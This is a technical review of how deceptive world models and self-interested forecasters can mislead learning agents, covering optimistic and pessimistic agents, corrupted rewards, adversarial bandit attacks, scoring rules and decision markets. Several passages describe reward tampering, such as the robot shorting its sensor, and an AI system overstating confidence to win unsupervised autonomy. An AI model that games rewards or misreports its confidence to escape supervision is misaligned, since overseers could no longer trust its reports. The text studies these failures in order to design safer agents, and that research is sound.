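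In the five-action example, the true rewards are 0.4 for d, 0.6 for e, 0.7 for f, 0.9 for g and 0.3 for h. Shah's model has f as its target and predicts 0 for g and h. Suppose the plausible set also includes the true model, even with a low probability. The highest prediction in the set is then the true model's 0.9 for g, so the optimistic agent takes g, receives 0.9, and refutes Shah's model in the first episode.

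The general argument takes only a few lines. Let $r^*$ be the highest true reward of any action. While the true model is plausible, the optimistic agent acts only on predictions of at least $r^*$. Shah's model predicts the true reward for its target and no more than that for any other action, so

$$\max_a r_\nu(a)=r(a^\dagger)\le r^*.$$

The model can therefore determine the agent's choice only if its target is one of the best actions. If the target yields less than $r^*$, the model must understate the reward of every optimal action, so the agent refutes the model as soon as it takes one of those actions. Other models may delay this by overstating rewards, but the agent refutes each of those by acting on it.

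The deceptive model could target any action at least as good as the explorer's best (e, f or g) against BoMAI, but only g against the optimistic agent.

This gain disappears when the explorer already earns the highest possible reward. In the cancer research example, the explorer's best agenda and thousands of others all earn 1. Every target that works against BoMAI then also works against the optimistic agent, because the true model and Shah's model both predict 1 for it. If the agent's fixed tie-breaking order puts Shah's model first, the agent chooses the target, receives 1 as predicted, and does the same in every later episode. It loses no reward, and the effects of carrying out the agenda play no part in its choice.

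Shah's model would be weaker if the agent broke ties by listing every action for which some plausible model predicts the maximum reward and drawing one at random. The list would include every optimal agenda, because the true model predicts the maximum for each of them, and Shah's model could not change that. With 5,000 optimal agendas, the target would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of being drawn, and a single draw of almost any other agenda would refute Shah's model. Finer-grained rewards would reduce the number of ties. The agent would then output the agenda the operator scores highest, but that agenda might still be unsafe to carry out.

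A deceptive model can survive longer when rewards are random. At $z=0.01$, a model that puts the target action's chance of success at 0.65 when it is really 0.6 lasts about 850 trials. If the best action succeeds with probability 0.62, the agent loses only about 17 in reward over those trials, but it takes the target action in all of them.

Optimism also removes the protection that Cohen and colleagues designed for BoMAI. Their prior makes models that simulate the outside world improbable, but an optimistic agent ignores probabilities within the plausible set. It would act early on $\nu^\dagger$, the model that predicts maximum rewards for tampering with the computer's memory, even if that model had a probability of one in a billion. The agent could exclude all models below some probability, but this might also exclude the true model, and Shah's model could then again lead the agent to f.

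### Models that overstate their target

A deceptive model has more influence on an optimistic agent if it overstates rewards. Suppose a model is right about everything except h, for which it predicts a reward of 1 instead of 0.3. The agent takes h, receives 0.3, refutes the model and goes on to g. It loses 0.6 in reward by testing h.

The optimistic agent tries h whatever the probability of the deceptive model, whereas a Bayes-mixture agent with $\gamma=0.9$ tries it only if that probability is above 37.5%. For the Bayes-mixture agent, staying with g is worth 9. Trying h is worth 10 if the deceptive model is right, and 8.4 if the agent receives 0.3 once and then returns to g.

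A set of $N$ overstating models can lead an optimistic agent to run $N$ tests, whether the models recommend different actions or all recommend the same one. Suppose model $i$ predicts that h gives 0.3 on the first $i-1$ tries and 1 on every later try. If try $i$ gives 0.3, it refutes model $i$, but model $i+1$ still predicts 1 on the next try, so the agent takes h $N$ times in a row. The error bound for optimistic agents allows for this because it grows with the number of models.

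A model's predictions can also determine when the agent tests it. If the model predicts that h will give 1 from step 1,000 onwards and is otherwise accurate, the agent takes g for 999 steps and then h. During those 999 steps, the agent observes nothing that distinguishes the model from a fully accurate one.

A model can control more than one action by delaying the promised reward. At $\gamma=0.9$, an optimistic agent with a steady reward of 0.3 would accept up to 11 unrewarded steps for a promised reward of 1 per step forever. With a steady reward of 0.5, which has a value of 5, it would accept up to six, because the promise is worth 5.31 when delayed by six steps and 4.78 when delayed by seven. The model can prescribe the action for each of the six steps, and the agent doesn't find that the reward is missing until the seventh.

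More patient agents accept longer delays. With the same steady reward of 0.5, the limit is 68 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ and 692 at $\gamma=0.999$.

Following one model can also make another more attractive. A model that predicts 13 unrewarded steps before the reward is unattractive at the start, with a value of only 2.54. But once the agent has taken the first seven of those steps while following a different model, six remain and the value is 5.31. Ten models arranged in this way could keep the agent without reward for 70 steps.

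### When one test is enough

These losses are modest because the agent can return to its earlier choice after a failed test, but it cannot return if the action leads into a trap. If the model's purpose is to bring about some event, such as sending a message that nobody can retract, a single test is also enough to achieve this, and refuting the model afterwards does not undo the event.

Sunehag and Hutter say that their error bounds do not guarantee good performance. They describe an agent that first rules out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. The error bounds apply to the remaining actions, which may not include the best one. In their example of one action that leads to heaven and one that leads to hell, the agent would rule out both and would have to reconsider them.

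This precaution lets models that understate rewards influence the agent again. In the five-action example, a plausible model that correctly predicts disaster from h protects the agent, but a model that incorrectly predicts disaster from g rules out g just as effectively. The agent then takes f and loses 0.2 at every step.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* shows that the danger extends beyond optimistic agents to every agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The proof uses environments that resemble overstating models. For any computable policy, such as walking off a cliff, and any $n$, there is an environment that matches the true one until the agent has followed the policy $n$ times, then gives the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped after $n-1$ attempts would be far from optimal in that environment. It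 cannot tell that environment from the true one, so it has to try again. Since this holds for every $n$, the agent must try the policy infinitely often in any situation that keeps recurring.

If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ this bound is 37% after 100 attempts and 1% after 459. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it reaches a point where it can no longer do anything that might destroy it. The paper calls this outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in that position has lost much of its ability to act.

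The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. Thompson sampling and Inq end up destroyed or incapacitated even without this assumption. For agents that meet only the weak standard, the result is slightly weaker, because the chance of destruction may still recur, but less and less often.

One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, and it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Similarly, the researchers think it is reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring.

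An optimistic agent with a finite set of models tries only actions that look best under one of those models, so its danger depends on how many of them overstate rewards and which actions look best under them. A designer who adds models to make sure the set includes the true one may therefore also lead the agent to test more dangerous actions.

### Decisions without feedback

Even a harmless test can't refute a model if the agent never learns the result. Suppose an operator scores only half of the agent's decisions, but the agent tries to earn a good score on all of them. A deceptive model correctly predicts every score the operator gives, and predicts 1 for h on the other decisions. The optimistic agent takes h on every unscored decision and gives up 0.6 each time, and no observation ever counts against the model. A Bayes-mixture agent would do this only if it assigned the model a probability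 above six sevenths.

An optimistic agent needs feedback to refute models that overstate rewards. Without feedback, these models survive along with those that understate rewards, and the agent acts on the most exaggerated one.

Random checks would help if the model could not predict them. If the operator scored each of these decisions with 5% probability, the agent would take h 20 times on average before a score refuted the model. Checks made after the decision are no use against an action that causes irreversible harm.

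An agent could instead ask a person before it acts. One participant in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about an algorithm that imitates a human, proposed a version of this. The agent predicts which of two actions the human would choose. It discards all models with a prior below $\delta$, a level that the true model's prior is known to exceed, and assumes that the deceptive models together have a prior of at most $\varepsilon$. It then adds up the priors of the unrefuted models that predict each action. If one action's total is larger by more than $\varepsilon$, the deceptive models cannot have put it ahead, so the agent acts without asking. It also does so if all the models agree. Otherwise it asks the human.

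While the total prior of the remaining models is much larger than $\varepsilon$, each question removes about half of it. After that, at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ models are left, and each question removes at least one. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% and $\delta$ is one in a million, the agent asks about seven questions in the first phase and up to 10,000 in the second. Another participant thought it quite possible that $\varepsilon/\delta$ is $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the agent could need far more questions than it could ever ask.

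### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic agent instead. The agent adds models to its plausible set, from most to least probable under its posterior, until their combined posterior probability exceeds $\beta$.

With the true model in the set, pessimism and optimism have opposite weaknesses in the five-action example:

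| Other models in the set | Optimistic agent takes | Pessimistic agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's model with target f | g | f |
| Two such models, with targets f and g | g | e |
| A model that predicts 1 for h | h once, then g | g |

A model that overstates rewards cannot mislead the pessimistic agent, because the true model limits the worst case of h to 0.3. Shah's model makes the agent choose f by reducing the worst case of g to 0. When two such models have different targets, each reduces the worst case of the other's target to 0, and the agent falls back on the explorer's best action.

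Since a pessimistic agent does not explore, Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, which may be a human or a policy that people already trust. At each step, the agent samples a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would get if both models were right. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is 0.

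Deferring to the mentor can refute a model that understates a reward. Suppose a false model with 99% of the probability predicts 0 for g, the true model has the other 1% and predicts 0.9, and the agent knows that its mentor would take g. The agent expects 0.7 from f, so it defers when it draws the true model and the margin is below the difference of 0.2. It draws the true model on one step in 100, and if the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it is below 0.2 one time in ten. The agent therefore defers on about one step in 1,000, and the first time it does, the reward of 0.9 refutes the false model.

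Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually has a value at least close to that of the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the proofs do not establish how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

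Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a catastrophe that the designers cannot describe. It requires that the agent's models include programs complex enough to detect $E$. One of these models, $\mu_E$, matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. As long as $\mu_E$ is in the set, the worst case of any action that causes $E$ is 0, so the agent either finds something better or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

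$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_{\mu_E}},$$

where $w_{\mu_E}$ is the prior probability of $\mu_E$.

The agent's safety therefore depends on a model that may be false and that the agent never refutes. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior works similarly, but its false threat kept the agent from better rewards. Here the model keeps the agent from causing anything new, because the agent treats every unprecedented event as a possible end to all reward, whether the event would be a disaster or a medical breakthrough.

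The protection also requires extreme pessimism. If $\mu_E$ has a prior of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at the start, which would raise the probability of both the true model and $\mu_E$. They also cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor causes $E$ by accident and rewards continue, the agent refutes $\mu_E$ and loses its protection against causing $E$ again.

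### Hypotheses that promise a minimum

The agents discussed so far are either optimistic or pessimistic about everything they do not know. Vanessa Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes an agent that is optimistic about what it can learn and cautious about what will always be unpredictable.

Kosoy introduces the idea with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People typically pay less for a bet that pays $100 if it is on the second urn, whether they bet on red or black. No single probability of drawing red from that urn can explain paying less for both colors, but a range can. If the share of red balls in the second urn may be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a cautious person values either bet on it at $40 and either bet on the first urn at $50.

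In Kosoy's framework, a hypothesis assigns each action a whole set of probability distributions over outcomes, called a credal set. In every round the environment may use any distribution in the set, and it may choose according to what the agent has done before. A hypothesis $H$ therefore promises only a minimum expected reward for each action. In simplified form, the agent chooses

$$a\in\arg\max_a\;\max_{H}\;\min_{\zeta\in H(a)}\mathbb E_\zeta[r],$$

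where $H$ ranges over the hypotheses that it has not refuted. The maximum over $H$ makes the agent optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and the minimum makes it cautious about what happens under that hypothesis.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city sets its traffic lights every day. The average total number of trips from a residential area is unknown but constant, so the city can learn it. How these trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and even the lights, so the city prepares for the worst division. Kosoy compares the city's results with those of the best fixed setting of the lights under the worst driver behaviour that the true hypothesis allows. The total shortfall over $N$ days grows roughly as $\sqrt N$.

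In the five-action example, the mixed rule treats Shah's model as setting only minimum rewards, 0.7 for f and none for g. A reward of 0.9 from g would therefore not contradict the model. But the agent still takes g if another hypothesis sets a minimum of 0.9 for it. That hypothesis need not describe the environment completely. A correct minimum of 0.8 for g would be enough, which eases the requirement that the set contain the exact truth. However, the agent still takes h if a hypothesis wrongly sets a minimum of 1 for it, so the mixed rule offers no protection against models that overstate rewards or the traps they may lead to.

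The agent also learns little from hypotheses that only guarantee a minimum reward, because a reward above that minimum is consistent with every hypothesis that guarantees less. Kosoy notes that simple problems of this type often have poor regret bounds. Her results therefore assume that the agent usually observes more than the reward, such as the number of trips on each road.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) uses the same kind of hypotheses and measures how much reward an agent may be missing without noticing. It takes the models that nearly match the agent's current estimate on the actions the agent takes, and calculates how much better another action could be if one of those models were true. In one version, the limit on a model's distance from the estimate is gradual, so a model at twice the permitted squared distance still counts at half weight.

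The one-sided feedback that protects understating models also appears in Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025). In that setting, a learner may give several answers at once, and it makes no mistake if one of them is right and the true hypothesis allows them all. Kosoy relates this to "apple tasting", in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. She proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is either constant, proportional to $\sqrt N$ or equal to $N$, depending on the set of hypotheses.

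### Corrupted rewards

Testing a model that overstates rewards can refute it only if the observed reward is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned high scores by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If an optimistic agent tested a model that predicted this reading, it would observe the predicted reward and keep the model.

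Everitt and colleagues prove that without any assumptions about the corruption, no agent can do well in every environment. For each environment they construct a mirror image in which every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$, and they adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its average true rewards in the two add up to 1, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other. The robot might decide to bake cakes instead of standing in the shower, for example, but it cannot rule out that the reward for cakes is the corrupt one.

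A Bayesian agent can still do badly under milder conditions. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states, exclude traps, let the agent stay in any state, and make high true rewards common. Even then, in some problems the agent's average loss per step approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that limit is 0.9 out of a possible 1. This can happen even to an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward, because a corrupt state can produce the reading that the agent has come to regard as the best sign of a high true reward.

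Everitt and colleagues find two approaches more promising. An agent can learn about a state's reward from a source other than the signal in that state, such as stories about what people value. It can also choose at random among the states with high observed rewards. If 100 states have high observed rewards and two of them are corrupt, a random choice picks a corrupt one 2% of the time, while an agent that seeks the highest observed reward may always pick a corrupt one. Choosing at random helps only when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

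Corrupted rewards can also keep an agent from running the tests that would normally refute an understatement. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who sees which arm a bandit learner has chosen and can change the reward before the learner receives it. They showed that the attacker can make common learners, including upper-confidence-bound algorithms, choose a target arm almost every time, while the total change to the rewards grows only roughly logarithmically with the number of rounds. The attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms, so the learner seldom returns to them and the attacker seldom has to intervene.

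Suppose one arm has a true average reward of 0.9 and the target has 0.3, and the attacker changes every reward from the better arm to 0. The target then appears better by 0.3, and by UCB1's bound the learner plays the better arm at most about 1,230 times in a million rounds. The attacker removes at most about 1,100 in total reward, and the learner misses out on about 600,000.

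## Proofs about forecasters whose forecasts choose the action

Shah's model and the attacker on bandit learners both have aims beyond accuracy. Even a forecaster who wants only a good accuracy score can mislead a decision maker in the same way if the forecasts determine the decision maker's action.

A *scoring rule* sets the forecaster's payment, given the forecast and the outcome. It is *proper* if honesty gives the highest expected score, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. Take the score $1-(\text{outcome}-\text{forecast})^2$, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecaster who believes that success has probability $p$ and reports $f$ expects to score

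$$1-p(1-p)-(f-p)^2.$$

The last term is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when $f=p$, so the rule is strictly proper. The term $p(1-p)$ measures how unpredictable the outcome is. No forecast can reduce it for a given action, but a forecaster who influences the decision can reduce it by getting a more predictable action taken.

Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.1. The decision maker takes the action with the higher forecast and scores only that forecast, because the other action has no outcome to compare it with.

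| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Action taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | A | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | B | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | B | 0.65 |

Understating A raises the forecaster's score by 0.15 and lowers the decision maker's chance of success by 0.5. Nobody tries A, so the false forecast is never scored, and B succeeds one time in ten, as the forecaster said. Overstating B leads to the same action, but the decision maker then scores the false forecast.

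The forecaster favours predictable actions, which need not be bad ones. If A succeeded with probability 0.9 and B with 0.6, an honest forecaster would score 0.91 on average and have no reason to lie. Overstating an action's chance of success can also score better than honesty. If A succeeded with probability 0.4 and B with 0.1, an honest forecaster would average 0.76, while one who reported 0.41 for B would average 0.81. Understating A would be better still, with an average of 0.91.

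*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit whose patients have a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the hospital provides the extra care and the forecaster's expected quadratic score is 0.84. If the forecaster claims that mortality with extra care would be above 90%, the hospital withholds the care and the expected score is 0.91. Asking for a single forecast doesn't help. If the hospital gives extra care only when predicted mortality exceeds 70%, the highest-scoring forecast is exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care and 90% of them die. The forecaster's expected score is 0.87, compared with less than 0.59 for any forecast above 70%.

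### Always taking the best-looking action

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, proved that other scoring rules have the same problem. Their theorem concerns a decision maker who always takes the action with the best forecast and a scoring rule that is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. No symmetric rule ensures that the forecaster does best by leading the decision maker to the best action and being honest about that action, even if the forecaster may be dishonest about the others.

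The case of two outcomes shows why. Under any strictly proper rule, the expected score of an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of $p$, the probability of success. If the rule is also symmetric, $p$ and $1-p$ give the same expected score, so the function is lowest at 0.5. An honest forecaster therefore expects a higher score from an action with a 10% chance of success than from one with a 50% chance, although the decision maker prefers the second.

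Othman and Sandholm's own example uses the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. The two actions succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.25. An honest forecaster averages a score of −0.69, and one who reports 0.2 for the better action averages −0.56.

The theorem assumes one forecaster, a symmetric rule, and a decision maker who always follows the forecasts. Later results drop one or another of these assumptions.

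### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. He adapted a kind of prediction market in which forecasters take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the new forecast's score minus the previous one's. A decision market runs one such market for each action. The decision maker then takes the action that looks best and cancels the markets for the others.

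*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a forecaster expects to earn more by lying. A company will choose solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The market's forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the forecaster honestly corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the forecaster earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the forecaster corrects solar to 1/3 but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the forecaster expects to earn 2/9 for the correction.

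The market initially overstated how well solar would do, and an optimistic agent would have refuted this by trying solar. In this market, one forecaster already knows the truth but gets paid for it only if the company goes ahead with solar.

### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the decision maker choose at random, with some chance of taking each action. The decision maker also divides the score by the probability of the action taken. If $R(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ and $s_a$ is the expected score of its forecast once the action has been taken, the forecaster expects

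$$\sum_a R(a)\,\frac{s_a}{R(a)}=\sum_a s_a,$$

as if the decision maker tried and scored every action. The forecaster can still influence the probabilities but gains nothing by it.

In the example with A and B, suppose the decision maker takes the better-looking action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An honest forecaster has an expected score of $0.76+0.91=1.67$. Reporting 0.05 for A lowers the expected score to 1.37. This loss of 0.30 would be the same if the decision maker took the worse-looking action only once in a million decisions.

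Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can be strictly honest only if every action has some chance of being taken. Suppose two forecasters' beliefs differ only about an action that the decision maker will certainly not take. Any given report has the same expected score for both, so their two honest reports can't each be uniquely best, as strict properness requires. With one forecaster there are exceptions, but only for isolated forecasts, and each of these has another forecast arbitrarily close to it that gives every action a chance.

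Like an agent that explores at random, the decision maker sometimes takes an action that looks bad. With a 10% chance of B, the probability of success falls from 0.6 to 0.55. With a 0.1% chance, it would fall by only 0.0005, but a single score for B could then reach 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities make payments highly variable and expose the decision maker to large worst-case losses. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and that training an AI system with very small probabilities requires very large amounts of data.

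Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, point out that forecasters need only trust that every action has some chance of being chosen, without knowing the probabilities. The result assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score, however large the risk, and that they consider only the score of their current forecast. A forecaster who plans ahead may mislead other traders to earn more by correcting them later.

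The proof also requires that forecasters have no stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) designs scoring rules for experts who do have a stake, compensating them for what they lose when the decision maker takes an action they like less. These experts forecast something that the decision does not affect, so the rules address their preferences over actions but not the problem of missing outcomes.

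A forecaster's stake in the decision can also distort forecasts that the decision maker always scores. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) studies AI systems that get more autonomy when they report more confidence. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of completing a task and may act without supervision if it reports at least 80%. Under the quadratic score, reporting 80% instead of 70% lowers its expected score by only 0.01, so the system gains by overstating if acting alone is worth more than that to it. But the overstatement leaves evidence, because tasks reported at 80% succeed only 70% of the time.

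Some proposals avoid the need for random decisions by changing what the forecaster predicts. The 2023 paper on proxy forecasting suggests scoring forecasts of a proxy for the outcome. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proves that honest recommendations are a best response when the decision maker scores them against an external outcome that the advice cannot affect. This works for an investor who asks which of two listed shares to buy and can see both prices later, but not in the hospital, where nobody observes how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment.

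### A share in the outcome

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) drops the requirement that the rule treat all outcomes alike. An expert recommends an action, and the decision maker always takes it. If the expert owns a share of the result, the best recommendation for the decision maker is also the best for the expert. For example, an expert that owns a tenth of a project worth 1 if it succeeds expects 0.06 from A and 0.01 from B, so it recommends A.

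This reveals which action is best but not how good it is. To learn that as well, the decision maker can sell shares at a rising price. Suppose that $q$ shares cost $q^2/2$ in total, so the price of a little more is always $q$. An expert who gives the recommended action a success probability of $p$ expects a profit of

$$qp-\frac{q^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $q=p$. The expert recommends A, buys 0.6 shares and expects to earn 0.18. The size of the purchase reveals the probability. If he instead recommends B and buys the 0.1 shares it is worth, he earns 0.005. If he recommends B and buys 0.61 shares to make it look good, he expects to lose 0.125. Understating A therefore no longer pays, because success earns more than failure however predictable the failure is.

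Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving or selling the expert shares. Such a rule can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best action and its expected value to the decision maker, but nothing else about its outcome. Suppose the decision maker also paid for an accurate forecast of which of ten outcomes would occur. Under a quadratic score, an honest expert would earn 0.1 for recommending an action that leads to all ten equally often, and 1 for recommending an action that always leads to the same bad outcome, so the expert would have a reason to recommend the bad action.

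The method requires the decision maker to put a number on the value of every outcome. Hudson considers this difficult in general and notes that it can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker values or her ability to report it. The share then depends on the corrupted report, much as the household robot in the shower received the maximum reading.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when there are several experts, none can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, because an expert who could bet against the project would gain by recommending a bad action. Their result also rules out paying experts according to how much their information changes the decision maker's beliefs, which is part of the appeal of prediction markets. These conclusions apply when any expert's private information could overturn what the others have reported.

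### Competing forecasters

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the decision maker who always takes the best-looking action, but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster receives the score of his own forecast minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. If the forecasters disagree about an action, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast. The 2024 version of Hudson's paper calls this rule "optimistic", and the optimistic agent applies the same rule to models instead of forecasters.

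In the example with A and B, two honest forecasters each earn 0. Suppose both report 0.05 for A. The decision maker takes B and they still earn 0, because B's greater predictability helps both equally. But if either tells the truth by raising his forecast for A to 0.6, the decision maker believes it and takes A. He then expects to earn 0.30, and the other forecaster expects to lose the same amount.

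Suppose both forecasters overstate B at 0.61. If one of them switches to his honest forecast of 0.1, the decision maker still takes B because of the other's forecast. The forecaster who switched expects to gain 0.26.

Hudson's theorem applies to two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. An honest forecaster expects to earn at least 0 whatever action the decision maker takes, because no forecast scores better than the truth. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing their forecast, each must expect to earn exactly 0. Any overstatement that leads to the wrong action, or any understatement of the best action, would let some forecaster earn more. So in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest.

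Forecasts for the other actions can still be false. Both forecasters could report 0 for B, since the decision maker would take A anyway. This is as harmless as a model understating the reward of an inferior action while a more favourable model is still plausible.

Large errors about a good alternative are harder to sustain. If an added action C succeeds with probability 0.55 and one forecaster reports 0.3 for it, the other can report 0.61 so that the decision maker takes C. His error is then 0.06 and his rival's is 0.25, so he expects to gain 0.059 under the quadratic score. With this score, no forecast for C can be off by more than 0.05 in equilibrium, the gap between C and A.

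Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric score produces these incentives, and concludes that the incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident. Other forms of competition can make forecasts worse. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* cites a 2023 result by Witkowski and colleagues that giving a prize only to the best forecaster encourages exaggeration.

A decision maker may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. Averaging all the forecasts works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard axiom of expected utility theory, but it can fail with three. Suppose all three report 0 for A, which succeeds with probability 0.6, and 0.55 for C. Even if one of them reported 1 for A and 0 for C, the averages would be 0.33 for A and 0.37 for C, and the decision maker would still take C. No forecaster can therefore profit by correcting the understatement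 alone. Under the optimistic rule, one honest forecast for A would be enough to make the decision maker take A. Hudson shows that averaging also works with larger groups if the decision maker occasionally leaves out a forecaster at random.

Competition between forecasters can also make random decisions less harmful. A decision maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can randomize among only those she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. Under some conditions on how she randomizes, the forecasts for those actions are honest in equilibrium, and she never has to take a catastrophic action.

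A forecast can influence details that the listed actions leave open. In Hudson's example, a professor chooses a restaurant without saying what she will order, and a forecast that she won't enjoy her meal leads her to order something cheap. She can avoid this by listing every dish at every restaurant. To spare the forecasters from assessing each dish, she can repeatedly split the list in half and ask them which half is better, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million options.

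### When forecasters know different things

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the truth. This assumption plays the same role as including the true model among those an optimistic agent considers. If all the forecasters wrongly believe that A's chance is 0.05, none of them expects to gain by raising the forecast, so A stays untried.

A forecaster who knows more than his rival can also gain by lying. Suppose both know that A succeeds with probability 0.6, but only one knows that C succeeds with probability 0.55. The other believes C's probability is 0.3. If the informed forecaster tells the truth, the decision maker takes A and he earns 0. If he reports 0.61 for C, she takes C, and he expects to earn 0.059 because his rival's forecast for C is less accurate than his. Her chance of success falls by 0.05. With two forecasters and the quadratic score, he gains from such a lie only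 if his own error is smaller than his rival's, so the lie cannot lower her chance of success by more than the size of his rival's error.

Hudson's result is consistent with Oesterheld and Conitzer's because theirs allows one expert to know something that overturns the others' reports, and Hudson's proof excludes that case. Hudson says the main theoretical gap is the case where forecasters have different information.

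The proof also doesn't cover forecasters with aims beyond accuracy. Someone who wants B taken can report 0.61 for it and accept an expected loss of 0.26. He can't get B taken by understating A, as long as one rival reports A honestly. With competition, then, he can only overstate B, and the decision maker tests that claim by taking B. If B does irreversible harm, a single test may be enough to cause it.

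Forecasters might also act on the world directly to make it easier or harder to predict. One commenter on *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a forum post about the method, argues that zero-sum scores remove both motives, because such changes help or hurt all forecasters equally. The commenter gives no proof, and the argument would not cover a change that only one forecaster knew how to predict.

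## Experiments with simulated agents, learned reward models and people

The proofs about optimistic agents assume that the agent keeps an explicit list of models and removes those that fail. Most learning systems keep no such list. A neural network may hold only one or two estimates of each action's value and adjust them as data arrive, and people are even less systematic. These learners usually correct overstatements sooner than understatements, provided that they keep acting and compare their estimates with the rewards they receive. Otherwise, an overstatement can last as long as an understatement.

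### General agents in grid worlds

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) ran the first experiments with AIXI's variants in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, comparing them in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. A dispenser on one tile gives 100 points with probability 0.75 at every step the agent spends there. The agent sees only which neighbouring tiles are walls, so it has to stand on the dispenser to recognise it. The agents looked six steps ahead and simulated 600 possible futures per decision. The scores are averages over 50 runs.

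In the simpler of two setups, the agent knew the layout and had one model for each possible location of the dispenser, all equally probable at the start. Every false model overstates the reward on one tile. An agent that acts on such a model goes to that tile, and each unrewarded step there divides the model's odds against models that put the dispenser elsewhere by four, so no false model in this set can keep the agent in one place for long.

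That helps to explain why an agent that plans with a single model did well. The minimum description length (MDL) agent, a relative of the most-probable-model agent, follows the simplest model it has not refuted. Since the models' programs were all about equally long, Aslanides and colleagues ranked them by where they placed the dispenser, row by row from the agent's starting corner. In mazes where the dispenser always gave a reward, this agent clearly outperformed a Bayes-mixture agent with equal priors. It checked the nearby tiles first, while the Bayes-mixture agent headed deeper into the maze, where it placed much of its probability. The MDL agent's model always predicts a reward that the agent goes and looks for, whereas the most-probable-model agent in the three-action example got stuck because the model it followed did not overstate any reward.

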